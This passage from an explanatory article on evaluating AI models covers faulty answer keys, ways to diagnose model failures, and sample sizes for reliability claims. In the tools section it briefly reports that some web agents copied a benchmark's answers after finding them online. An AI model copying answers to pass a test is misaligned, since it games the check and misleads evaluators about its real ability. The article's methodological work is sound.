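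As a model improves, errors in a test's answer key account for a larger share of its failures. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, and a model is marked wrong on all of those questions. Errors in the key then cause 12% of its failures if it gets 60% of the other questions right, and 72% if it gets 98% of them right. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that for the five most accurate of 103 image-recognition models, 42–48% of errors on one difficult test were on images with suspect labels.

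The share was higher still when Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check 308 apparent failures on six physics tests. The physicists attributed 194 to a faulty question or key, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. For four of the tests, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Such questions are more likely to have faulty keys, so the model's share of all failures was probably higher than 19 in 308.

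Success on a faulty question can also mislead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 software repairs that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but that name was not in the task description. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While solving one of them, the model recalled a parameter from a later version of the software. The tests required that parameter, but it was not in the task description. The model had probably seen the answer in training.

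Auditors who can't read every question can start with the most suspicious ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) flagged questions using the pattern of right and wrong answers across models. The answer key was wrong or debatable for 81% of the flagged questions, compared with 3% of the rest.

### Repeating and rewording

If a model fails once and then succeeds on some repeats, it can probably do the task, but not reliably. Ansari's team removed the faulty physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by academic experts. On the remaining physics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.7% per attempt and solved 91.4% at least once in four attempts.

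Guessing can produce the same pattern. On a question with four options, eight random guesses include at least one right answer 90% of the time. Five or more right answers out of eight would be better evidence, since guessing achieves that less than 3% of the time. Even with that threshold, a model that guessed on all 60 questions in a retest would pass one or two of them on average.

Plain repeats are also the control for most of the later tests. Suppose a model solves each task in a set 40% of the time, and the evaluator collects the tasks it failed on its first attempt. A new prompt that makes no difference will appear to fix 40% of them. The evaluator should therefore give the old and new prompts the same number of attempts. Trying the new prompt on tasks the model already solved will show whether the prompt breaks anything.

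When a model makes the same mistake every time, rewording the question can help identify the kind of failure. Ansari and colleagues describe a question that asked for the sum of three numbers. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128. If a plainer wording fixed this, the model had misread the question. Someone else should check that the new wording has the same answer and gives no extra help. If the model still fails, the evaluator has shown only that the wordings they tried don't fix the mistake.

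### Thinking and answer format

If a model succeeds with thinking, it has the knowledge and skill to reach the answer by working through intermediate steps. Replacing the thinking with filler of the same length shows how much of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues did this with "Let me think." Boman also suggests giving the model correct reasoning with one step altered. If the final answer changes to match the altered step, the model is using the text. If thinking doesn't help, the model may have run out of tokens or started down a wrong path, so the failure shows little about its ability.

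A change of format can separate a wrong answer from a badly reported one, but an easier format also makes guessing easier. Suppose a model fails 40 open questions and then gets 19 right when it can choose from four options. If it either knows the answer or guesses at random, the share it knows is

(s − c) / (1 − c),

where s is its success rate and c is the chance level. Here that gives (0.475 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 30%, or about 12 questions instead of 19. Even those 12 show only that the model can recognise the answer, since choosing from a list is easier than producing it.

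The evaluator should also confirm that the format changed. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a program that was supposed to give answer options a different style of label. It stored the new style in a field that the prompt-building code never read, so the models received the old prompt. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the label style made no difference.

Boman recommends testing the threshold alone by keeping the model's answer scores fixed and changing only how the software chooses between them. The evaluator should test the new threshold on questions not used to set it and count any new false alarms, as Villuri and colleagues did. If no threshold helps, a probe may still find the answer, though the model may be unable to use it.

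### Facts, tools and further training

Suppose a model fails to identify which of two composers was born first. The evaluator can add both birth years to the prompt and, as a control, run a separate prompt with a sentence of the same length about where the composers were born. If only the years help, the model can compare dates but either hasn't stored these or failed to recall them. Distinguishing these two cases requires a test of storage, such as WikiProfile. If the years don't help, the problem may be the comparison or the way the question is phrased.

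*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) applies the same idea to tasks with several steps, using 12 models that accept images as well as text. It puts fixed answers to the earlier steps into the prompt to test whether a model fails a later step because that step is hard for it or only because it carried an earlier mistake forward.

Adding a tool shows what the model can do with that tool, which may be all a user needs. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which installing missing Python packages improved agents' results on a cybersecurity test by 10%. They also found that some web agents copied a benchmark's answers after coming across them online. Both count as successes with tools, and only the logs show which one occurred. If a tool doesn't help, the logs should show whether the agent used it and whether the tool worked.

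Fine-tuning comes last because it changes the model. As in METR's elicitation procedure, the evaluator measures the result on held-out tasks. But the training may have taught the skill instead of bringing it out, so a weaker model should get the same training. Suppose the main model's score rises from 10% to 70%. If the weaker model's score rises only from 8% to 12%, the examples alone were probably not enough to teach the skill, and the main model probably already had much of it. If the weaker model reaches 65%, the training probably taught the skill.

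One weakness of this control is that a stronger model may simply learn faster. Using very few examples, as Greenblatt and colleagues did, reduces the problem. If fine-tuning fails, the examples may have been poor or too few.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly and fails 60. The evaluator goes through the tests in order and assigns each failure to the first test that resolves it:

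| Result | Failures | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Grading error | 8 | Correct the key or the scoring program |
| Right on some repeats | 20 | Check or vote on several answers, or post-train for consistency |
| Right with thinking | 12 | Turn thinking on |
| Right after a change of format | 8 | Change the prompt or the way software reads the answer |
| Right when given the fact | 4 | Provide search or the relevant documents |
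| Never right | 8 | Try a stronger model, or give the work to a person |

Rewording, tools and fine-tuning fixed none of the last eight. Voting will help with the second group only when the right answer is also the most common one.

Correcting the eight grading errors raises the score from 70% to 74%. The model can answer 192 of the 200 questions, or 96%, under at least one of the conditions, so a large share of its failures are failures in use. The 74% may still be slightly too high, because the evaluator hasn't checked whether any of the 140 answers originally graded as correct were wrong.

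If the evaluator had not checked the answer key, the eight correct answers would have kept failing every test. The "never right" group would have doubled to 16, half of them the evaluator's mistakes. Bad labels caused a similar distortion in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), which measures how often agents understand a situation correctly but choose the wrong action. Removing records with faulty labels raised the share of such errors for one model, Gemma, from 81.0% to 88.5% on simulated household tasks.

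The order of the other tests matters too, because several of them may fix the same failure. A question that the model sometimes gets right on a repeat might also be right every time with thinking. The table shows one way the 52 real failures could overlap:

| Test | Order above | Reverse order | Each test on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Thinking | 12 | 18 | 28 |
| Format | 8 | 10 | 10 |
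| Missing fact | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| None of these | 8 | 8 | |

Missing facts seem to explain only four failures in the original order but 14 in the reverse order, because each failure is assigned to the first test that succeeds. Both counts are correct, but the first makes search look hardly worth adding. The last column is the most useful for choosing a remedy, and it shows that thinking fixes the most failures on its own, at 28. The column adds up to 72 because some failures are counted more than once.

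The same eight failures remain unresolved whatever the order of the tests. Some might need two changes at once, such as supplying a missing fact and allowing time to reason about it, and testing one change at a time can't detect this.

### Sample sizes for reliability claims

After fixing the failures, a developer may want to claim that the model now succeeds 99% of the time. If its true failure rate is ε, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − ε)^n. For 95% confidence, that chance must be 5% or less, which gives the formula in *RubricWorld* (2026):

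n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3 / ε.

If n trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and calculates an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful outputs after 520 trials without one.

Any failure raises the number of trials needed, as *CORE-RL* (2026) points out. For 95% confidence, the numbers are:

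| Claimed success rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The developer should choose a column before starting. If they plan 299 trials but are willing to extend the test to 473 after one failure, a model that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If they fix the fault instead, they have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

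A model that succeeds 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, so failing the test doesn't show that a model's true success rate is below 99%.

Much stronger claims are impractical to test this way. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. Very large tests are possible when a computer can generate the questions and check the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used million-trial evaluations on simple mathematical problems built from templates. On one template, it estimated failure rates of 0.025% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a difference that a few hundred trials would almost certainly miss.

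### Why repeats do not replace new tasks

The formula requires independent trials, and 300 runs of one task are not 300 independent samples of the work a model will do. Take a model that always solves 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, like model B in the section on consistency. Its failure rate is ten times what a 99% claim allows, but it may still look perfect if the test has few tasks:

| Test design | Chance of 300 successes | Failure rate on new tasks is below (95% confidence) |
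|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, once each | practically zero | 1% |
| 30 tasks, 10 times each | 4% | 10% |
| 10 tasks, 30 times each | 35% | 26% |
| 1 task, 300 times | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows what 300 clean trials would establish if the evaluator cautiously counted each task only once. The variance of a measured success rate shows why repeats can't make up for missing tasks. With T tasks and K repeats of each, it is

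v/T + w/(TK),

where v is the variance in success rates between tasks and w is the average variance between repeats of the same task. More repeats shrink only the second term, whereas more tasks shrink both. For the model in the table, w is zero and v is 0.09, so with ten tasks the standard error is 9.5 percentage points however often the evaluator repeats them.

Repeated runs of the same task are still the right test for a company that will run one fixed task thousands of times. To support a claim about a whole type of work, the tasks have to be a fair sample of that work, so 300 versions of the same refund request would be much weaker evidence than 300 different requests.

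Extra copies of a model aren't independent either. If an agent makes a mistake 1% of the time and an independent reviewer misses 1% of mistakes, only one task in 10,000 ends with an undetected error. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their error rates overstates the pair's reliability.

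Pan and colleagues argue that anyone who claims reliability also has to define failure and state the conditions of use. "99% reliable at refunds" could mean that the customer got the right amount, or that the agent also followed company policy and kept the customer's data private. A change to the model, the prompt or the tools can invalidate the old evidence, so the developer has to retest whatever the change affects.
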